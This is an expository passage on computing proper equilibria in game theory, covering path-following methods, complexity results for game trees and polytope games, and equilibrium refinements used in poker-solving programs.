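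On this last piece, the probability *x* must satisfy 2*x*² + 2*x* = 1, which a program solves with Newton's method. Starting from a guess of 0.4, the method gives 0.3667 and then 0.36603, which is correct to five decimal places. On a curved piece, the program takes a short step in the path's current direction, which puts it slightly off the path, and then uses Newton's method to return.

Gerard van der Laan and others proposed a different method in 1999. It divides the space of profiles into small cells and moves from one cell to the next, so it can handle corners. Hou and colleagues note that methods of this type often become inefficient on large problems because their step size is difficult to adapt.

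### Smooth paths

More recent methods remove the corners. Cao, Chen and Dang (2023), in *A Differentiable Path-Following Method with a Compact Formulation to Compute Proper Equilibria*, add square roots of the probabilities to the players' payoffs, multiplied by a variable that shrinks to zero. A simple choice between two strategies shows the effect. Suppose the first earns *g* more than the second, and the player chooses its probability *p* to maximise

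$$p\,g+t\bigl(\sqrt p+\sqrt{1-p}\bigr)$$

The slope of a square root is infinite at zero, so the player always gives both strategies some probability. When *t* is 0.1, *p* is 0.5 if the strategies tie and about 0.78 if *g* is 0.05. When *t* is 0.01, the same *g* raises *p* to about 0.992. The player's choice now changes smoothly with the payoffs, and it approaches an ordinary best reply as *t* goes to 0.

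The square roots alone wouldn't lead to a proper equilibrium. As with logarithmic control costs, worse mistakes are less likely, but their probability relative to smaller mistakes doesn't go to zero. A method for computing a proper equilibrium must therefore also impose Myerson's ranking. Cao and colleagues do this with a formulation of ε-proper equilibrium that needs only a polynomial number of variables and equations.

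They also propose a substitute that is easier to compute, *perfect d-proper equilibrium*, which relaxes Myerson's requirements but keeps Selten's. *Smooth path-following approaches to determining refinements of Nash equilibrium in strategic form* (2014), a doctoral thesis from City University of Hong Kong, shows that every finite game has one and that smaller values of *d* bring it closer to properness. In the examples Cao and colleagues tried, perfect *d*-proper equilibria were still proper when *d* was rather large. Myerson's game suggests why a looser requirement can be enough, since (2, 2) is ruled out if strategy 3 is less than half as likely as strategy 1.

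Another smooth method adapts the tracing procedure that John Harsanyi introduced in 1975 to select one Nash equilibrium among several. Each player begins with a prior belief about what the others will do. The procedure gives weight *t* to the payoff against this prior and weight 1 − *t* to the payoff against the others' current strategies. At *t* = 1 each player plays a best reply to the prior, and as *t* falls to 0 the players respond more to each other's current strategies.

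The original procedure can lead to an equilibrium that isn't proper. In Myerson's game, suppose both players believe that the other will play strategies 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.05, 0.8 and 0.15. Strategy 2 is then the best reply and earns 0.25 more than strategy 1. Once both players use strategy 2, strategies 1 and 2 earn the same against current play, so the prior still determines the best reply. Strategy 2 earns 0.25*t* more than strategy 1 for every positive *t*, and the procedure ends at (2, 2).

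*Extensions of Harsanyi's Linear Tracing Procedure for Selecting a Proper Equilibrium*, a 2025 thesis from the same university, adds perturbations so that the path leads to a proper equilibrium instead. It proves that a smooth path exists from a unique starting point. A second version, based on Harsanyi's logarithmic tracing procedure, approximates the first and is meant to be faster. Users can choose the starting point, which matters in games with several proper equilibria. For example, if two friends each choose one of two cafés and both expect the other to prefer the first, tracing leads them both to the first café.

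### What the numerical methods guarantee

The theorems about smooth paths concern the limit, but a program has to stop while ε or *t* is still positive. In the earlier game where B pays −1 against left and 1,000 against right, if a path stopped at ε = 0.01, the row player would nearly always play B, although the only equilibrium is (T, left). This error can be found by comparing payoffs, because (B, left) isn't even a Nash equilibrium. If the path stopped near a Nash equilibrium that wasn't proper, the error could be much harder to detect, since checking properness with three or more players is ∃ℝ-complete.

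The number of steps also has no known polynomial bound. The path may turn back many times, and rounding errors or overly long steps can move a program onto a different curve. An algorithm guaranteed to find points near proper equilibria in polynomial time could be used to solve every problem in FIXPa in polynomial time.

Cao and colleagues describe their method as numerically stable and efficient in tests, and the 2025 thesis reports the same of its tracing procedures. Both assessments come from the methods' own developers, who belong to one closely connected research group. According to the thesis, few papers study how to compute a proper equilibrium, and even fewer demonstrate an effective method. Hou and colleagues have since extended the smooth-path approach to game trees, where the payoff table may be too large to write down.

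## Games too large for a payoff table

A game tree can be far smaller than its payoff table, because each complete plan is a pure strategy and the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Miltersen and Sørensen, who had a polynomial-time method for zero-sum trees, asked in 2008 how hard the general case is. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues showed that finding a proper equilibrium of a game tree's payoff table is PPAD-complete for two players and FIXPa-complete for three or more. The problem is therefore no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, although they had set out to prove that it was.

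### Ranking mistakes at one decision at a time

An algorithm can avoid working with complete plans by ranking mistakes separately at each information set, which leads to a quasi-proper equilibrium. Hansen and Lund showed in 2021 that computing one is PPAD-complete for two players, if the answer is symbolic, and FIXPa-complete for three or more.

Hansen and Lund's method for two players uses one weight for each sequence of a player's own actions, as Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel's linear program does. At each information set, the weights of the available actions must add up to the weight of the sequence that leads there. Hansen and Lund also require these weights to lie in an ε-permutahedron. Suppose a player first chooses among three actions and then, after one of them, between two more. The weights at the first decision are an average of reorderings of (1 − ε − ε², ε, ε²). If the sequence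 that leads to the second decision has weight ρ, the weights there are an average of reorderings of (ρ − ε⁴, ε⁴). The fourth power keeps a mistake at the second decision small compared with ρ, even if the player got there through the worst mistake at the first and ρ is only ε².

Lemke's method solves the resulting linear complementarity problem. If each player has only one decision, the constraints are the same as Sørensen's for payoff tables. For three or more players, Hansen and Lund reuse the operator that lowers probabilities until they rank correctly. They apply it at each information set, using the best payoff that can follow each action.

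A quasi-proper equilibrium need not be proper, because properness also compares mistakes at different information sets. A game from Hou and colleagues shows the difference. Player 1 stops or goes on, and player 2 chooses *l* or *r* without seeing which. If player 1 goes on, player 1 then sees player 2's choice and makes a good or a bad move:

| | *l* | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| **stop** | 0, 2 | 6, 2 |
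| **go on, then good move** | 4, 2 | 5, 2 |
| **go on, then bad move** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose player 1 goes on, and would make the bad move with probability *a* after *l* and *b* after *r*. Player 2 then gets 2 − 2*a* from *l* and 2 − *b* from *r*. Quasi-properness requires both mistakes to be rare but doesn't restrict their relative probabilities, so we can set *b* = 2*a*, which makes player 2 indifferent. Going on is at least as good for player 1 as stopping if player 2 chooses *l* with probability at least 1/5, so all such profiles are quasi-proper.

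Only two of them are proper. If player 2 plays *l* with probability *q*, planning the bad move after *l* lowers player 1's expected payoff by 2*q*, and planning it after *r* lowers it by 4(1 − *q*). If *q* is below 2/3, the first mistake lowers the payoff less and is therefore much more common, so player 2 should switch to *r*. If *q* is above 2/3, the second is much more common, so player 2 should always play *l*. This leaves *q* = 2/3 and *q* = 1. The game has one more proper equilibrium, in which player 1 stops and player 2 plays *r*.

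### Why sorting the plans is too hard

Kohlberg and Mertens's construction compares mistakes across the whole game, because it sorts complete plans from best to worst and gives them weights 1, ε, ε² and so on. Consider a player with *d* separate yes-or-no decisions, where each wrong answer lowers the player's payoff by its own amount and these losses add up. A plan is a list of *d* zeros and ones, with a 1 for each mistake. The other players' payoffs depend only on the total weight of the plans containing each mistake, so an algorithm doesn't need to output the weights of all 2ᵈ plans. But Zhang and colleagues prove that finding even the largest term in one of these totals is #P-hard.

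#P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions there are, when each solution is easy to check. One of its hard problems is to count the sets of items that fit in a knapsack. Suppose the items weigh 2, 3 and 4, and the knapsack holds 5. Five of the eight possible sets fit: the empty set, each item alone, and the items weighing 2 and 3 together.

To turn this into a game, let three mistakes reduce the payoff by 2, 3 and 4, and add a fourth that reduces it by 5.5. The best plan that includes the fourth mistake is to make that mistake alone. Exactly five plans are better, one for each set that fits. They have weights 1, ε, ε², ε³ and ε⁴, so the plan with only the fourth mistake has weight ε⁵, and its exponent is the number of sets that fit. The same construction works for any knapsack if the added mistake reduces the payoff by half a unit more than the knapsack's capacity. A polynomial-time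 algorithm for computing the exponent would therefore also count the sets, which would imply P = NP.

### Ranking single mistakes

Properness doesn't require exact powers of ε, and many ways of distributing probability among the plans give the same total weights of the mistakes. Zhang and colleagues use this freedom to avoid sorting the plans.

Suppose a player has three decisions, each with one possible mistake, and the mistakes are numbered from the smallest loss in payoff to the largest. Their total probabilities are η, η² and η³, where η is a small number. The simplest way to get these totals is to make only the first mistake with probability η, only the second with probability η², only the third with probability η³, and otherwise none. But this gives probability zero to the four plans that combine mistakes, and every plan must have positive probability.

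We can fix this without changing the totals, because

$$(1,1,0)+(0,0,0)=(1,0,0)+(0,1,0)$$

We can move a small amount of probability from the two plans on the right to the two on the left, which lets us give the plan that combines the first two mistakes any probability well below η². Similar equations work for the other combinations. A combined plan is never better than a plan with just one of its mistakes, so these moves can always give it enough probability.

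With η = 0.0001, the same totals work for two different sets of costs:

| Mistakes in the plan | Cost if the mistakes cost 1, 2, 4 | Probability | Cost if they cost 2, 3, 4 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.9999 | 0 | 0.9999 |
| first | 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| second | 2 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| first and second | 3 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 | 10⁻¹³ |
| third | 4 | 8.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 4 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹³ |
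| first and third | 5 | 10⁻¹³ | 6 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| second and third | 6 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| all three | 7 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 9 | 10⁻¹⁶ |

In both cases, each plan has less than 0.12 times the probability of any plan with a higher payoff, so the player's strategy meets Myerson's condition for ε = 0.12. The plan that combines the first two mistakes ranks ahead of the third mistake in one case and behind it in the other, but an algorithm doesn't need to determine this order. It only sorts the three mistakes by the payoff they lose and outputs η, η² and η³. Kohlberg and Mertens's weights would differ between the two cases, because the largest term for the third mistake is ε⁴ in the first and ε³ in the second.

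### Ranking sequences in a game tree

In a general tree, one move can determine which later moves are available, so a mistake may not have a separate cost. Zhang and colleagues instead rank each sequence of a player's moves by the highest payoff the player can get from any plan that includes it. In the game with the good and bad moves, if player 2 plays *l* and *r* equally often, player 1's sequences have these values:

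| Sequence | Best plan that includes it | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| go on; good move after *l*; good move after *r* | good move after both | 4.5 |
| bad move after *l* | bad after *l*, good after *r* | 3.5 |
| stop | stop | 3 |
| bad move after *r* | good after *l*, bad after *r* | 2.5 |

A sequence may have at most ε times the weight of any higher-value sequence of the same player, even if the two pass through different information sets. Here, stopping must be much rarer than planning the bad move after *l*, and planning the bad move after *r* must be rarer still. An algorithm can compute all the values by working backwards through the tree.

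Zhang and colleagues proved that the limits of profiles following this rule are exactly the proper equilibria of the payoff table. Hou and colleagues independently proved the same equivalence at about the same time.

One direction has a short proof. Suppose sequence σ has a lower value than sequence τ. Then every plan that includes σ is worse than the best plan that includes τ, so in an ε-proper equilibrium its probability is at most ε times that of the best plan. If the player has *N* plans, the weight of σ is at most *N*ε times the weight of τ, and *N*ε still goes to zero as ε does.

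To prove the other direction, we move probability between plans, as on the cube. For example, suppose one plan makes the bad move after both *l* and *r*, and another makes it after neither. Moving equal probability from these two plans to the plan with the bad move only after *l* and the plan with it only after *r* leaves all sequence weights unchanged. In general, we can write any plan as a linear combination of the best plans for its sequences, with some negative coefficients. We can therefore put the probabilities of the remaining plans in the right order without changing the weight of any sequence.

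The rest of the proof uses a component that Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues built for conditional inequalities. The function computes the sequences' values from the current profile, and the component then finds weights that follow the rule. For two-player games and polymatrix trees, the function is piecewise linear, so the problem is in PPAD. In general games with three or more players, the function multiplies the opponents' weights, and the problem is in FIXPa.

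### Probabilities too small to write down

An ε-proper equilibrium of a tree can involve doubly exponentially small probabilities. Suppose the mistakes at *d* yes-or-no decisions cost 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $2^{d-1}$. Every plan that includes the last mistake is worse than every plan that doesn't. There are $2^{d-1}$ plans without it, all with different costs, so even for ε = 1/2 the last mistake can have a total probability of at most

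$$\frac{2^{d-1}}{2^{\,2^{d-1}}}$$

With 20 decisions, this number has more than 157,000 zeros after the decimal point, and each further decision roughly doubles the number of zeros.

Ranking the sequences doesn't require probabilities nearly as small. With 20 decisions and η = 0.001, the last mistake has probability 10⁻⁶⁰, which is far too large for the profile to be ε-proper, even for ε = 1/2. But profiles that rank the sequences correctly have the same limits as ε-proper ones, so an algorithm that only needs the limit never has to compute the much smaller probabilities that ε-properness requires.

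For two players, Zhang and colleagues write the rule as a linear complementarity problem and use a 2017 result by Gabriele Farina and Nicola Gatti to find the limit. Each solution of such a problem has a pattern of which variables are zero. Farina and Gatti showed that there is a positive number ε*, short enough to write down, such that any pattern that works at ε* also works for every smaller ε. The algorithm solves the problem at ε*, keeps the pattern and sets ε to 0. In the earlier two-by-two example of Lemke's method, the pattern kept the second strategy at its minimum weight, and setting ε to 0 gave (top, left).

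With three or more players, the circuit squares a number repeatedly to obtain a small enough ε, as it does for payoff tables.

### Arbitrary linear constraints

The sequence weights of a game tree satisfy linear constraints of a particular kind. A polytope game allows any linear constraints, and the corners of the set they define are the player's pure strategies. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player polytope game is still PPAD-complete, but Zhang and colleagues prove that finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard. The problem remains NP-hard even if both players always get the same payoff and player 2 has only two pure strategies.

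The proof starts from the Partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For example, 1, 2 and 3 can be split this way because 1 + 2 = 3, but 1, 2 and 5 can't. If we put a plus sign on the numbers in one group and a minus sign on those in the other, the two groups have equal sums when the signed sum *S* is 0.

Player 1 chooses a multiplier between −1 and 1 for each number, subject to the constraint that *S* is at most 1. The corners of this set are the splits with *S* of at most 1 and some points on the boundary *S* = 1, where a multiplier can be a fraction. Player 1 also has an extra pure strategy, "pass". Both players get *S*, or −1/2 if player 1 passes, plus a small bonus or penalty that applies if player 2 plays 1. This is too small to affect how player 1's strategies rank:

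| Player 1's pure strategy | Main payoff | Bonus if player 2 plays 1 (in small units) |
|---|---|---|
| on the boundary *S* = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| an equal split | 0 | +1 |
| pass | −1/2 | −1 |
| any other split | −1 or less | +2 or more |

Player 1 almost always plays a strategy in the first row, which leaves player 2 indifferent between 0 and 1. Player 2's choice therefore depends on player 1's most common mistakes. If an equal split exists, as with 1, 2 and 3, equal splits are much more common than passing, so player 2 plays 1. If there is none, as with 1, 2 and 5, passing is the most common mistake, so player 2 plays 0. Player 2's strategy in every proper equilibrium therefore shows whether the numbers can be split equally.

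The constraint *S* ≤ 1 prevents the method for trees from working here. Without it, player 1's best strategy would be to put a plus sign on every number, and an equal split would combine several separate mistakes. We could then change the equal split's probability without affecting the averages that player 2 responds to, as on the cube. With the constraint, *S* is exactly 1 for all the best strategies, so any probability on equal splits lowers the average of *S*.

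Candidates are easy to produce, because pairing any strategy of player 1 on the boundary with 0 and with 1 gives two profiles, one of which is proper. Telling which is hard, so checking whether a given profile is proper is also NP-hard. The reduction shows whether an equal split exists but doesn't find one. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether finding a proper equilibrium is also as hard as finding solutions to NP problems.

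Polytope games appear to be the first natural class of games in which finding an equilibrium refinement is harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. For payoff tables and game trees, finding a perfect, quasi-perfect, quasi-proper or proper equilibrium has the same complexity as finding a Nash equilibrium. Unless NP equals coNP, no problem in PPAD is NP-hard, so the difference is real. (Payoff-maximising Nash equilibria are also NP-hard to find, but that criterion doesn't involve trembles.) Finding a proper equilibrium is also the first equilibrium problem known to be harder for polytope games than for game trees. Its exact complexity for polytope games is still open, as is the question of which linear constraints allow an efficient method.

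### Potential games

The players in this reduction always get the same payoff, so their game is a potential game. In a potential game, a single function of the strategy profile, called the potential, changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. Here, the shared payoff is the potential.

For game trees with a potential, Zhang and colleagues place the problem of finding a proper equilibrium in PLS (polynomial local search), the class of problems that reduce to finding a solution that no small change improves. Making improvements until none are left always finds such a solution, but it may take exponentially many steps.

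Myerson's three-by-three game shows how such a search works. In the game of orderings with ε = 0.1, the players' average payoff is about −0.12 if both start with the ordering 2, 1, 3. It rises to −0.06 when one player switches to 1, 2, 3, and to 0.65 when the other does the same. No other ordering raises it further, and letting ε go to 0 gives the proper equilibrium (1, 1). In a game tree, players rank sequences instead of complete plans.

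If the game is also polymatrix, the problem is in CLS (continuous local search), the class of problems that reduce to finding a point where gradient descent on a continuous function can make no further progress. John Fearnley and others proved that CLS contains exactly the problems in both PPAD and PLS. Finding a proper equilibrium of a polymatrix tree with a potential is in both classes because it can be done either by finding a fixed point or by local search.

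### A numerical method for game trees

Hou and colleagues use the ranking of sequences to compute proper equilibria numerically for any number of players. Their method sets a minimum total weight for certain groups of sequences, much as Rado's inequalities do for groups of strategies. There can be exponentially many groups, but dynamic programming gives an equivalent description of polynomial size. The minimums can shrink at different rates for different players, so the limits include every proper equilibrium, unlike the limits of the game of orderings.

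They then follow a smooth path from a starting point the user chooses. One version adds logarithms of the weights to the payoffs, and the other adds entropy terms. In the game with the good and bad moves, different starting points lead to different proper equilibria.

They tested both versions on two types of random tree, with 20 games for each size. These are some of the results, with times in seconds:

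| Tree type | Players | Moves per play, at most | Actions per move | Median time, logarithms | Median time, entropy | Failures, logarithms | Failures, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 148 | 328 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1,561 | 2,516 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 307 | 1,077 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 2,234 | – | 5% | 100% |

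The logarithmic version is faster and more reliable, but it takes more than half an hour on trees with at most 128 endpoints. A run counted as a success if the path parameter fell below 0.0001 within the limits on time and steps, but meeting that criterion doesn't confirm that the result is close to a proper equilibrium. Hou and colleagues didn't compare their method with ones that use the payoff table, because the table grows exponentially. But one player has only 27 pure strategies in the second game size listed above, so a comparison was probably feasible for the smaller games. The experiments show that the method works on small trees, but they don't show at what size it becomes faster than using the table.

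### Refinements in game-solving programs

Programs for poker and similar games often compute a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and improve it during play by solving the part of the game tree that lies ahead. To keep the new strategy from being worse than the blueprint, they solve a modified version of that part, called a gadget game. In one kind of gadget game, the opponent can either play on, or stop and take the payoff that a best reply to the blueprint would have earned.

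Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) point out in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* that a Nash equilibrium of a gadget game can include poor play. They give a version of matching pennies in which one player can also forfeit and lose 1, which is always worse than guessing. If the blueprint forfeits half the time, continuing to forfeit that often is a Nash equilibrium of the gadget game, because the opponent can stop instead of playing on.

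The proposed remedy is a refinement called *gadget game sequential equilibrium*. It requires the opponent to choose every option in the added part of the game with some small probability, so forfeiting is no longer optimal. This is much weaker than properness because the opponent trembles only at the added decisions, and the relative sizes of the trembles come from a fixed prior, not from how much each mistake lowers the opponent's payoff.

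Kubíček and colleagues tested the refinement on small versions of Goofspiel, Leduc hold'em and Liar's dice, with 45 blueprints for each game. They measured exploitability, the amount above the game's value that an opponent can win with a best reply. The refinement didn't increase exploitability and often lowered it, in some cases by more than half.
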